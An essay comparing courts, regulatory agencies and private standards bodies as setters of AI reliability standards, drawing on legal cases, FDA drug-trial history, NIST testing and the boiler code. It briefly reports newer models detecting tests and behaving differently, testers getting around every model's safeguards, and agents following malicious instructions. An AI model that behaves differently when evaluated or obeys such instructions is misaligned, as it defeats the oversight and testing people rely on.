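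In his 1992 article *The Path to The T.J. Hooper*, law professor Richard Epstein pointed out that the trial judge had found radios nearly universal on coastal tugs, because captains brought their own. On that reading, the trial judge had already reached the right result by enforcing a good custom, and Hand overruled a bad custom that hardly existed. Epstein also thought the industry had good reason to develop sensible customs because barge owners choose which tugs to hire. That argument is weaker for benefit claimants, who do not choose the agency's software.

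### Eye tests for patients under 40

Courts normally defer more to doctors than to tug owners, and treat a doctor who follows the profession's custom as having met the legal standard. Washington State's Supreme Court departed from this practice in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Barbara Helling had seen the same eye specialists for years before they tested her for glaucoma at 32, and by then she had lost her peripheral vision. Expert witnesses for both sides agreed that the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, because only about 1 in 25,000 of them had the disease. A jury found for the doctors, but the Supreme Court cited *The T.J. Hooper*, described the pressure test as simple, cheap and harmless, and ruled that the doctors had been negligent as a matter of law.

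If the test had cost $10, finding one young patient would have cost $250,000, and a court could reasonably value a young woman's sight at more than that. But such a test also produces false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 2 per cent of healthy patients, 500 people would need further examination, and would worry in the meantime, for each case it found. The court did not weigh this harm. Fuller's objection to courts applies in this medical setting because the patient who had lost her sight was in court but the 500 were not.

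Washington's legislature responded in 1975 with a statute that required a patient to prove that the doctor lacked the skill, care and learning "possessed" by others in the profession. The court ruled in 1979 that the statute had not overturned *Helling*, partly because legislators had dropped the word "practiced" from an earlier draft. Doctors might possess the knowledge to run a test without normally running it.

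Jerry Wiley surveyed eye specialists for a 1981 study and found little sign that the ruling had changed their practice, largely because many already tested younger patients. So in both famous cases where judges overruled a custom, later research suggests that many practitioners were already doing what the court demanded. The cases show that courts can set a technical requirement against expert opinion, but they are weak evidence that doing so improves safety.

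### Judges of reliability

Courts also decide what counts as reliable evidence, a question close to the one AI standards must address. The leading case, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), concerned whether a drug for morning sickness had caused birth defects. The US Supreme Court told federal judges to examine an expert's method before letting a jury hear it. They should ask whether the method can be and has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed it, what its known or potential error rate is, what standards govern its use, and whether the field accepts it.

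*Daubert* made error rates a legal question, but the Supreme Court did not say what rate would be too high, and trial judges have often admitted methods without knowing the rate. American courts had accepted fingerprint evidence for about a century before the FBI published a large study of examiners' mistakes in 2011. President Obama's science advisers concluded in 2016 that the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 based on the FBI's data and 1 in 18 based on a police laboratory's, but judges have mostly continued to admit fingerprint evidence.

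The federal judiciary has spent more than three years considering a similar check for AI. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which now contains the *Daubert* approach, covers expert witnesses but does not clearly cover a technician who presses a button and reads out the software's conclusion. In May 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, a body of judges and lawyers, voted 8 to 1 to publish a proposed Rule 707 to close that gap, with the Justice Department dissenting, according to the law firm Proskauer.

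The committee's revised text of May 2026 would normally require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced its result. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) attached a note on what judges should check:

- whether the training data represent the population in the case
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances
- whether its records allow someone to reproduce or audit the output
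- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party have access to it
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works

This is a respectable verification requirement, and the second item would catch software that passed its tests on typed forms but read handwriting in the disputed case. The note twice mentions a low error rate but gives no figure. On Cuéllar's point about explanation, it says a judge should usually exclude a system's results if nobody can explain how it reached them, but that validation studies showing few errors can overcome the problem. Accepting statistical proof in place of reasons seems right for a court that wants to know whether an output is accurate, but it is less satisfactory for a claimant who wants to know why the agency flagged her.

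Proposed FRE 707 may never take effect. On 7 May 2026 the committee decided to consult technology experts before publishing the revised text for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) said the rule was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee scheduled a symposium for October on whether it needs a rule at all. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

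Opinion is divided on whether the gap matters. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed the rule as a way to stop parties from using AI to avoid the scrutiny that human experts face. Grimm and Grossman (2026), a former federal judge and a computer science professor, have long insisted that parties must prove AI evidence valid, but they think Rule 702 is the better place for that requirement. A witness at a U.S. Courts (2026) hearing had searched for cases in which someone offered a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert, and found none. In response to critics who feared that the rule would let in AI evidence without an expert, Andrea Roth of Berkeley wrote that "the status quo already allows this" (quoted in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*).

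### What AI rulings have decided

The best-known American rulings of 2025 on harm from AI, apart from driving cases, left the technical questions open. In February a federal judge in Minnesota let families sue the insurer UnitedHealth for breach of contract over software it allegedly used to cut off elderly patients' nursing care. The families allege an error rate of 90 per cent, based on the share of denials that reviewers overturned on appeal. By their own account only about 0.2 per cent of patients appeal, and those who do probably have the strongest cases, so the figure is weak evidence of the error rate among the rest. A trial would have to determine the error rate for all patients. In May a federal judge in California let rejected job applicants over 40 join a collective claim that Workday's screening software discriminated by age.

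The ruling closest to the reliability question went against the claimant. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzlement, and Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. The judge dismissed the claim in May 2025. Among other reasons, she found that Walters had not shown what a careful developer would have done differently, and that holding OpenAI liable merely for releasing a system that makes mistakes would impose liability without fault. Someone who sues over an unreliable system therefore has to present a technical standard in court, and few people can afford to develop one.

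Two days later a federal judge in Florida allowed most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* to proceed. Megan Garcia blames the company's chatbot for the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The judge treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design, which lets a jury consider whether a safer design was available. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury will decide that question in this case. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered seven companies, including Character Technologies, to supply information about safety measures for chatbot companions, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025).

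None of these four rulings defined a test method or an acceptable error rate. Three decided only whether a lawsuit could continue, and settlements often end such cases before anyone rules on the engineering.

Legislators are already trying to change what courts may decide. OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would free developers of the most advanced models from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic opposed the bill. In October, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation that would instead make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

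### Objections to rule by lawsuit

Critics object that a judge sees one case at a time, and *Helling* supports their objection. Class actions help a little, since a court that hears thousands of claimants together can look at error rates across them. But class actions still leave out the people who would be worse off under the standard the claimants want.

Courts also act after the harm, but companies may take care beforehand because they expect to pay later. The economist Steven Shavell developed this theory, and driverless cars are now a test of it. Pasquale (2019), in *Data-Informed Duties in AI Development*, adds that judges and regulators should decide who is responsible for what while the technology is still young. But deterrence requires a defendant who can pay, and steamboat owners often could not. It also requires a victim who can sue. Benefit claimants often cannot, because American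 courts generally do not allow negligence claims between strangers for purely financial losses, and governments have some immunity. Tort law is much better suited to physical injury than to financial loss.

The cost of experts adds to the imbalance. When Texas passed an AI law in 2025, budget officials assumed the state's attorney general would need $4 million a year for outside experts to litigate AI cases, according to Texas Policy Research's *AI Governance Is Shifting From Legislatures to Courts and Bureaucrats*. A claimant who has lost $600 has no such budget. Federal judges could help by appointing neutral experts, but they rarely do.

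Rulings also differ from place to place. *Helling* bound doctors only in Washington, and few other states followed it. Defenders of courts answer that this variation limits the damage from a bad rule and lets other courts watch the results. That works for eye tests, but a company that sells one model everywhere may face incompatible demands, or may build to the strictest court's standard.

Texas Policy Research, an advocacy group that favours limited government, objects that judges set AI policy through precedent without answering to voters, and that legislators tend to ratify the results later. Washington's legislature did try to reverse *Helling* within a year or so, although the court's reading of the new statute limited its effect. Scherer's proposal avoids much of the accountability problem by having legislatures set the principles, agencies write the detailed requirements and courts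 allocate responsibility after an AI system causes harm.

### Asking a court to stop a model

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would give courts a very different job by requiring the government to get a judge's order before blocking a model. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that the Commerce Department would have to bring the case and that no other agency could suspend a model. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Rijo (2026), in *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, a court could halt a model for 45 days. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, Commerce could act on its own written finding.

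One reason to involve a judge is that an official who can stop a product by signing a finding could use that power against a company the president dislikes, whereas a judge would demand evidence and hear the company's answer. But most of the advantages that Cuéllar and others see in courts come from judging harm that has already happened. Here the judge would have to predict a catastrophe with no past cases to draw on. The draft's thresholds specify how large the disaster must be but not how probable. The government would also have to prove its case quickly against a company that knows far more about the model.

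Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the text put some of the company's existing proposals into legislative language and left out other measures it wants in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply and rejects it, arguing that a company's draft becomes the starting point for negotiation.

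## The case for regulatory agencies

A court considers software errors when somebody sues, and a legislature may not return to a subject for years, while an agency can work on one subject all the time. James Landis, who helped design the US Securities and Exchange Commission, defended agencies on this ground in his 1938 Yale lectures, *The Administrative Process*. In a passage Scherer quotes, he wrote that expertise comes only from the ability and desire to spend "fifty-two weeks a year, year after year" on a particular problem.

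Landis also argued that agencies have powers judges lack. A judge normally has to rely on the evidence the parties bring, whereas an agency can send out its own investigators, write a rule for the whole industry and enforce it. He wanted agencies to have all the authority they needed "to plan, to promote, and to police". In the welfare example, an agency could demand every vendor's test results, notice that the software often wrongly flags seasonal workers, require separate tests for those workers and penalise vendors that skip them.

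This case depends on keeping politicians at a distance. Cuéllar (2015) writes in *James Landis and the Dilemmas of Administrative Government* that Landis was deeply sceptical of democratic politics and complained that professionalism in ordinary government departments had suffered under "political superiors". A presidential committee had already attacked independent agencies in 1937, calling them a "headless 'fourth branch'" of government.

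Landis himself later lost enthusiasm for regulatory commissions. Ritchie's *Reforming the Regulatory Process* traces this to Landis's time as chairman of the Civil Aeronautics Board in the 1940s and his later work as a lawyer for a company with business before the board. As chairman, he opposed airline subsidies and tried to block the airlines' expansion. The industry fought his reappointment, and President Truman declined to renominate him. By 1960 he was advising President-elect Kennedy on reforming the agencies, and had come to favour a larger role for the president.

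### How "adequate and well-controlled" acquired a meaning

The best evidence for Landis's original view comes from the FDA, which turned four words in a statute into a verification requirement for every new medicine.

From 1938 a company had to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked, and could start selling it after 60 days if the agency did not object. According to the agency's former chief counsel, quoted in Junod's *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials*, much of what companies sent in was letters from doctors who had tried free samples on their patients. One doctor had given a drug to eight patients and reported that "they all got along fine". Such letters prove little, because many patients recover without treatment. A controlled trial avoids this problem by comparing patients who take the drug with similar patients who do not. A British team published a celebrated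 controlled trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis in 1948, but an expert estimated in 1951 that 45 per cent of clinical trials still had no control group.

In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to provide "substantial evidence" that a drug was effective. American lawyers regard that as a low bar, but a last-minute compromise added that the evidence must consist of "adequate and well-controlled investigations". Congress defined neither term. The drug companies missed the importance of the phrase, but a government lawyer saw at once that it "gives us all kinds of power".

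The FDA was not yet expert enough to use that power well. Junod notes that researchers at the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration knew more about good trials than FDA staff did. For several years, companies learned what the agency wanted mainly from its rejection letters. Officials stayed out of trial design partly because they feared that anyone who had helped design a trial could not judge its results neutrally.

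Regulators learned to judge effectiveness from a backlog of older drugs. The 1962 law also covered drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and about 4,000 of these were still on sale. In 1966 the FDA hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and the academy set up 30 panels of experts. The panels examined about 16,500 claims that companies made for these drugs and found 70 per cent of them unsupported. Only 434 drugs worked for everything their makers claimed, but most worked for something. *A New and Improved (Updated) List of Pending DESI Program Proceedings* (Karst, 2016) reproduces figures the FDA gave Congress, which show that about 2,225 of some 3,400 products had proved effective for at least one use by 1984.

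Removing the drugs that failed review was harder than identifying them. Courts blocked the FDA's early attempts to withdraw drugs, including Upjohn's combination product Panalba, and each manufacturer could ask for a formal hearing. Herbert Ley, a doctor who ran the FDA's drug bureau and then the agency, therefore backed a regulation that defined "adequate and well-controlled" studies and denied a hearing to any company without evidence from such studies. A federal court blocked the first version, issued in September 1969, because the FDA had not given the public proper notice. The agency reissued it in May 1970.

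The Supreme Court later printed the regulation as an appendix to its opinion in *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973), which FindLaw reproduces. A company's report on a trial had to include:

- a clear statement of what the trial was meant to find out
- a way of choosing suitable patients and assigning them to groups that minimised bias, with groups comparable in age, sex and severity of illness
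- the methods of observing and recording results, including any "blinding" that kept patients or doctors from knowing who received the drug
- a comparison with a control group, which could receive no treatment, a placebo or an established drug, or could consist of well-documented past patients
- a summary of the analysis, including any statistical methods

Companies could not rely on uncontrolled studies alone, and the FDA would not consider isolated case reports at all. The head of the FDA's drug bureau could waive any of the criteria for a particular trial.

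The list contains no numerical thresholds, such as a minimum number of patients or a minimum benefit, though in practice the FDA normally expected two successful trials. Under the usual statistical convention, a useless drug will appear to work in about 1 trial in 40, so the chance that it appears to work in two independent trials is about 1 in 1,600. The agency fixed the kind of evidence by regulation and left most decisions about the amount to its reviewers, who could adjust it for a rare disease without going back to Congress.

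Hynson made Lutrexin, a drug for premature labour, threatened miscarriage and period pain. To show that it worked, the company sent the academy's panel a list of publications, an unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. After reviewing further material, the FDA refused the company a hearing and withdrew approval of the drug. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation. Justice William Douglas wrote that Congress had regarded doctors' impressions, "no matter how fervently held", as treacherous, and that the FDA could not clear the market of doubtful drugs if it had to hold a hearing on each one. But Hynson won its hearing because a majority of the justices thought it had submitted enough evidence to deserve one.

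According to a footnote in the opinion, the FDA could turn a company away without a hearing only for breaking a precise rule. Anybody can see whether a study includes a statistical analysis, but whether its patients were "suitable" is open to argument. Similarly, an AI regulator could check from a document whether a vendor had tested 3,000 randomly drawn claims, but would probably need a hearing to decide whether the claims were "representative".

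The programme removed more than 1,000 ineffective drugs and combinations. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, recalled that most of the old studies were "inadequate beyond belief". He said companies later began to specify in advance what a trial would measure and how they would analyse it.

But the last cases have taken decades. FDA's *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)* lists a May 2026 final decision on some hormone combinations, in a file that dates from 1976. Five proceedings remain open, and companies may sell the drugs involved until those proceedings end. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the new law had more than halved the number of new drugs reaching the market each year, although other researchers attributed part of the fall to causes that also affected countries without such a law. *Analysis of Supportive Evidence for US Food and Drug Administration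 Approvals*, a study of drugs approved in 2020, notes that the FDA keeps broad discretion over how much evidence is enough and that its standards have loosened.

The FDA had two advantages that an AI regulator may lack. First, companies had to run trials to sell their drugs. Second, medical researchers had already worked out what a good trial looked like, so no party in the Supreme Court case disputed the scientific principles in the regulation. Statisticians know what a good test of fraud-detection software looks like, but researchers have not reached similar agreement on how to show that a general-purpose model is safe.

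### Agencies that measure

The FDA decides whether a product is good enough and can keep it off the market. Other agencies set binding rules without approving each product first. Under American vehicle safety rules, for example, carmakers certify their own cars. Some agencies only test products or publish measurement methods, and leave buyers, legislators or courts to decide whether the results are good enough.

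The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, is mainly a measurement agency. Congress told it to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, and it published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023 after public workshops and drafts. The framework has four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. It advises organisations to test systems under conditions similar to actual use and to document the results, but it expressly does not set a tolerable level of risk. A welfare agency that followed it would learn that it needed a limit on wrongful flags and a test, but would still have to choose both. Voluntary guidance can later gain legal force. Texas's 2025 AI law, for example, offers a defence to some companies that substantially follow NIST's framework.

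NIST's face-recognition tests are much more specific. Since 2017 developers have been able to submit software at any time, with limits on how often, and NIST runs it on photographs the developers have not seen, including visa and police pictures. It reports how often the software wrongly matches pictures of two different people, and how often it fails to match two pictures of the same person. To compare products fairly, NIST fixes the rate of false matches, for example at one in a million, and counts how many true matches each product misses.

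In 2019 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published results by race, age and sex for 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers, using more than 18 million photographs. Many algorithms falsely matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggested that more varied training data could reduce the gap. No vendor had to run this study, and few could have.

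A shared test also saves money. An agency could pay once to verify a large set of honest benefit claims, then use that set to test every vendor's software, as long as it kept the claims secret.

Publication alone did not protect people from misuse. In January 2020, three weeks after NIST released its findings, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams for a theft he had not committed, following a false face-recognition match. The police department had set no error limit, and NIST had no power to impose one.

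### Test centres in Washington and London

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in late 2023. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and made it the industry's main point of contact for government testing. It makes voluntary agreements with developers, evaluates models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological weapons, helps write guidelines and assesses foreign systems. That September it reported that AI agents built on Chinese company DeepSeek's most secure model, of those it tested, were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models.

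The centre's resources are small. Congress gave it up to $10 million for the 2026 financial year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In June the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation and authorise $20 million a year until 2032. Obernolte called that figure "insufficient" and proposed raising it to $100 million and removing a cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire. He then withdrew both amendments, acknowledging that nobody yet knew the right numbers. Congress has not passed the bill, and even if it does, it would still have to approve the money each year.

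The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader and its independence. Chris Fall resigned as director after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In October the administration planned to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information and gives the centre yet another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A month later ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) described a tiny division that had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

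Landis would have recognised the problem with political superiors. Ending publication may do more damage, because a measurement agency influences buyers and legislators mainly through its results. There are reasons to keep some findings secret, since a detailed report on how a model helps with hacking could help hackers. But a centre that publishes nothing cannot build the public record that made NIST's face-recognition tests useful, and outsiders cannot tell whether its conclusions suit the White House.

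Britain's AI Security Institute has similar duties and more capacity. Ministers launched its predecessor in 2023 with £100 million, and the institute now has more than 100 technical staff. It is part of a government department, tests models before and after release through voluntary agreements, and publishes research and its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use. In December 2025 it reported that its testers had found a way around the safeguards of every system they had examined, but that this took much longer on some newer models. It is not a regulator, so developers can release a model despite its findings.

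Both institutes depend on companies' consent for access to unreleased models, and companies consent more readily when the agency asking cannot punish them. An agency with the FDA's powers could compel access, but companies would then have lawyers review every request before engineers saw it. Other governments have also found it easier to set up offices than to test systems. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most fairly well prepared in their institutions but weaker in evaluating models and verifying compliance.

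### Standards written under state direction

China's government handles both measurement and regulation. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, includes company engineers and researchers from state institutes, but the government's standards and internet regulators direct its work. Separately, in 2024 the industry ministry set a target of more than 50 new national and industry AI standards by 2026.

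In February 2024 TC260 issued security requirements for generative AI services, and a national standard based on them took effect in November 2025. The requirements include numerical thresholds of a kind that Western lawmakers have avoided. A provider must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, draw at least 1,000 at random and show that at least 90 per cent of the answers are acceptable. The service must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it ought to answer. The last rule is sensible because a service could otherwise pass by refusing everything.

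The standard is formally a recommendation, but in practice a company must register with the internet regulator before offering many public services, and it submits an assessment against the standard's requirements when it registers. Regulators had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

The Chinese state can set an exact threshold quickly and make companies use it, because one authority directs the drafting, checks compliance and controls access to the market. The state also decides what counts as an error. The standard lists 31 risks, and the first group covers violations of "core socialist values", such as content that incites people to subvert the state. Inaccuracy appears in the last group, chiefly for sensitive uses such as medical advice. Citizens cannot vote out the people who chose that order. Exact thresholds are therefore possible for generative AI, but they do not ensure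 that a standard measures the errors the public cares about.

### Judges, salaries and the next generation of AI

American companies can challenge an agency's rules in court, and they often win. A court struck down the FDA's first regulation on clinical trials because the agency had not given the required notice, and in 1992 another court struck down workplace exposure limits for 428 substances. Since then the Supreme Court has weakened agencies further. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 precedent under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what the statute means. Three days later the Court allowed companies to challenge a rule within six years of the date it first harms them, so a new company can challenge an old rule.

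Agencies still have room to decide technical questions after *Loper Bright*, which concerned the meaning of statutes. Judges review findings of fact under a separate test and overturn them if the agency acted arbitrarily or lacked substantial evidence. In *Baltimore Gas* (1983), a case about nuclear waste, the Court said that judges should generally be at their most deferential when an agency makes predictions at the frontiers of science. For example, a court would decide for itself whether a statute on "accuracy" covers errors that fall on one small group. If the agency then found that a product wrongly flagged 9.5 per cent of seasonal workers, the court would ask only whether the evidence reasonably supported that figure.

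Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. The majority in *Loper Bright* acknowledged that words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable" in a statute may leave an agency flexibility, within limits that courts enforce. A law telling a regulator to set "appropriate" accuracy levels would probably let the regulator choose the number, provided it explained its choice. An agency's reading of the law can still persuade a judge, especially if it rests on expertise and has stayed consistent.

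Questions of law will be hard to separate from questions of fact. In her dissent, Justice Elena Kagan gave the example of a statute that treats proteins differently from other drugs, which left the FDA to decide when a chain of amino acids counts as a protein. That question is about the meaning of a word, but answering it well takes a biochemist. AI laws will raise many similar questions, such as whether a company that retrains part of a model has made a new one. Agencies can ask Congress for explicit powers to reduce the risk that courts will reject their rules. The FDA's trial regulation would be fairly safe under the new approach, because in *Hynson*, eleven years before *Chevron*, the Court relied on the statute's words and history.

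None of this affects a voluntary framework much, since nobody has to obey it. An agency that only measures therefore avoids court challenges, but it cannot force anyone to comply.

Pay is a harder problem. Scherer points out that when a technology is new, the few people who understand it can command high salaries from companies, so agencies struggle to hire them when they would be most useful. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. CAISI could receive at most $10 million from Congress for 2026, a tenth of one such bonus.

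A regulator does not need to outbid Meta for the people who design models. The British institute hired its technical staff on salaries well below those at leading AI companies. The FDA relied on the academy's 30 panels when its own staff lacked the expertise, and since 1992 fees from drug companies have paid for a large share of its reviewers. However, an agency may hesitate to upset the companies that fund it. Regulators can also let industry employees do the checking, as American regulators do for much of aircraft certification, but those employees are still paid by the company they check.

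Scherer also doubts that expertise in AI will last. The field has changed direction several times, so specialists in today's systems may be poor judges of tomorrow's. An expert on image recognition may already know little about language models. Rulemaking can also be slow, as when the FDA needed almost eight years to define four words. An agency that has to analyse a rule's costs, obtain White House approval and take public comments may finish the rule after the product is obsolete.

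NIST's face recognition tests partly answer Scherer's objection, because they show that knowledge of sampling, controls and error rates goes out of date slowly. Between the 2014 and 2018 tests, developers replaced their older methods with neural networks, as complete a change as any Scherer had in mind. NIST did not have to start again, because its test compares the software's answers with the truth and does not depend on how the software works. The share of searches that failed to find the right person in a large database fell from about 4 per cent to 0.2 per cent, and NIST could quantify the improvement because it had kept the measure the same.

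An agency can test a system without knowing much about how it works when the system has one job and a right answer exists, as with face matching. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and newer ones sometimes detect that they are being tested and behave differently. Testers therefore need to know a good deal about how these models work, and that knowledge goes out of date.

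## The case for standards bodies

A standards body can draw on AI companies' experts without outbidding the companies for them, because the companies send their own engineers to its committees. There the engineers write rules alongside customers, academics and, less often, the people the rules are meant to protect.

Mueller and Yoo make the fullest case for leaving AI to such committees. Using a method they call "second-best", they identify the drawback that comes with each advantage of private standards, then ask whether a better-designed committee could reduce it and whether government regulation would share it. They organize the analysis under governance architecture (how rules emerge and compete), participation, agility and scale.

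### What private committees do well

If a regulator mandates a bad specification, every firm must follow it until the regulator changes it, whereas private standards have to attract users. Wi-Fi became the main way of connecting devices to a local network because it had better range and speed than Bluetooth, which many people had expected to win. Standards bodies compete too. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's protocols, and set up a separate consortium for web standards. Similarly, makers of medical AI could abandon a general standard that suited them badly and write their own, without first persuading a regulator that they were a special case.

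Mueller and Yoo's best argument on participation is that companies that run AI systems see them fail in use, so they can tell a committee which tests catch real faults. Mueller and Yoo also want outsiders to take part, because any test for bias involves a judgment about how much discrimination is tolerable. They accept that companies may exploit what they know, but reply that chip makers, cloud providers and model developers have different interests and so check one another. That is true, but it does not give people affected by AI systems, such as benefit claimants, a seat on the committee.

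The EU's AI Act illustrates why agility matters. European officials spent more than a year on a draft that assumed each AI system would have one purpose, and lawmakers had to rework it after ChatGPT appeared. A standards group can convene without a statute, and it is not exposed to the sort of ruling that struck down the FDA's first regulation on clinical trials. But standardising too early is also risky. In the 1980s an ISO committee planned a complete architecture for computer networks before engineers had built one. The IETF required working software before it approved a protocol, and its simpler protocols became the basis of the internet. A committee that standardises a reliability test before anyone has tried it on real systems could repeat ISO's mistake and give buyers false confidence.

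One argument for standards bodies is that companies anywhere can adopt a private standard, while a regulator's authority stops at the border. A vendor could then test its software once and sell it in many countries. World Trade Organization rules help by encouraging governments to base technical regulations on international standards, though with broad exceptions. Mueller and Yoo concede that AI needs uniformity less than the internet does, since a company can build different versions for different markets, and that governments interfere in private bodies. Delegates from Chinese companies were reportedly expected to bring back proof that they had voted for the candidate from Huawei in one leadership election at a telecoms standards group.

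### If nobody has to comply

A manufacturer adopts a plug standard because a plug that doesn't fit sockets won't sell. A company gains much less from a standard on wrongful flags, which costs money and mainly benefits claimants. Mueller and Yoo suggest that firms might comply anyway because they may fear stricter government rules if voluntary ones fail, and because following a recognised standard helps them defend themselves in court. A study published in 2000 by the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett supports the first reason. It found that American factories cut toxic emissions faster in states where environmental groups were stronger.

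Critics also predict a race to the bottom, in which companies take their business to whichever body writes the weakest rules. Mueller and Yoo respond with a hypothetical case in which the companies leave for a lenient body, while academics and civil society groups stay behind and write a strict standard. They argue that any company adopting the lenient version would have publicly rejected a more legitimate one, and would risk a backlash and then regulation. They assume that the people left behind could finish a technical standard without the companies' engineers or money.

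Both answers depend on a plausible threat of legislation. In the United States that threat is uncertain, because Congress has passed no law on the most advanced models and may still stop states from writing more of their own.

The bigger weakness is that the examples, Wi-Fi and the web's formats, are standards that let products work together, so a firm that ignores them ends up with an incompatible product. Roberts and Ziosi point out in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, a 2025 paper from the University of Oxford, that companies usually need a push from regulators, customers or public opinion before they adopt standards that limit harm to other people. AI reliability standards are mostly of this second kind, so a private safety standard is a fairer historical test.

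### The boiler code

On 20 March 1905 a boiler exploded at the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot up through the building, the floors collapsed, and fire trapped many of the workers. Fifty-eight people died. Investigators blamed a crack in a lap seam, where the two edges of a curved plate overlap and are riveted together. The overlap had hidden the crack from inspectors.

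In 1907 Massachusetts passed a boiler law that set up a board of the state's chief inspector and one representative each of boiler users, makers, insurers and operating engineers. Ohio followed in 1911, and makers now faced the prospect that a boiler legal in one state might be illegal in the next. That year the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), whose president ran a boiler company, appointed a committee to write one code for everybody. The committee circulated drafts to makers, insurers, inspectors and professors, and held hearings when makers objected. Early in 1915 it finished what engineers call the 1914 code.

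The code limited a boiler's working pressure, *P*, with a formula:

*P* = (*T* × *t* × *E*) / (*R* × *F*)

*T* is the tensile strength of the plate, the pull per square inch that breaks it. *t* is the plate's thickness, *E* is the strength of the riveted joint as a fraction of the solid plate's, and *R* is the boiler's inside radius. *F* is a factor of safety, which the committee set at 5 for new boilers. A boiler with a 36-inch radius, made of half-inch plate with a strength of 55,000 pounds per square inch and joints 85 per cent as strong as the plate, could run at 130 pounds per square inch. The code also allowed lengthwise lap seams only in boilers no more than 36 inches across and running at no more than 100 pounds. Every new boiler had to pass a water-pressure test at one and a half times its working pressure, the same margin that Congress had required on steamboats in 1852.

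An engineer could measure everything in the formula except *F*. With a factor of 4 instead of 5, the same boiler could have run at 162 pounds, and no calculation showed that 5 was right. The committee was deciding how much safety was worth paying for. There was little public argument about its choice, perhaps because owners and insurers also lost money when a boiler burst. ASME cut the factor to 4 in the middle of the century and to 3.5 in 1999, as steel and inspection improved, while Congress was much slower to adjust the Delaney Clause.

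The code was not binding until states and cities wrote it into law, as nearly every American state eventually did. In 1919 state inspectors formed a national board so that they would all accept the same stamp on a boiler.

Roughly 400 boilers a year exploded in the United States in the 1900s. By the middle of the century such explosions were rare, although boilers ran at much higher pressures. The code probably deserves some of the credit, but over the same decades insurers inspected the boilers they covered, steelmakers produced better plate, welding replaced riveted seams, and many factories scrapped their boilers and bought electricity. Comparing states that adopted the code early with those that adopted it late would give a better estimate of its effect than the national total does.

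The boiler code is good evidence that a private committee can write a precise safety standard and keep it up to date. But it is weak evidence that voluntary compliance works, because Massachusetts legislated first, the engineers built on its rules, and state inspectors enforced the result.

### From proposal to vote

At ISO, a national standards body usually proposes a new standard, and the countries on the relevant committee vote on whether to develop it. Experts write a draft, the committee comments, and the national bodies then have 12 weeks to vote on the revised text and send in more comments. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all the votes are against. Each country has one vote. Members review a published standard at least every five years.

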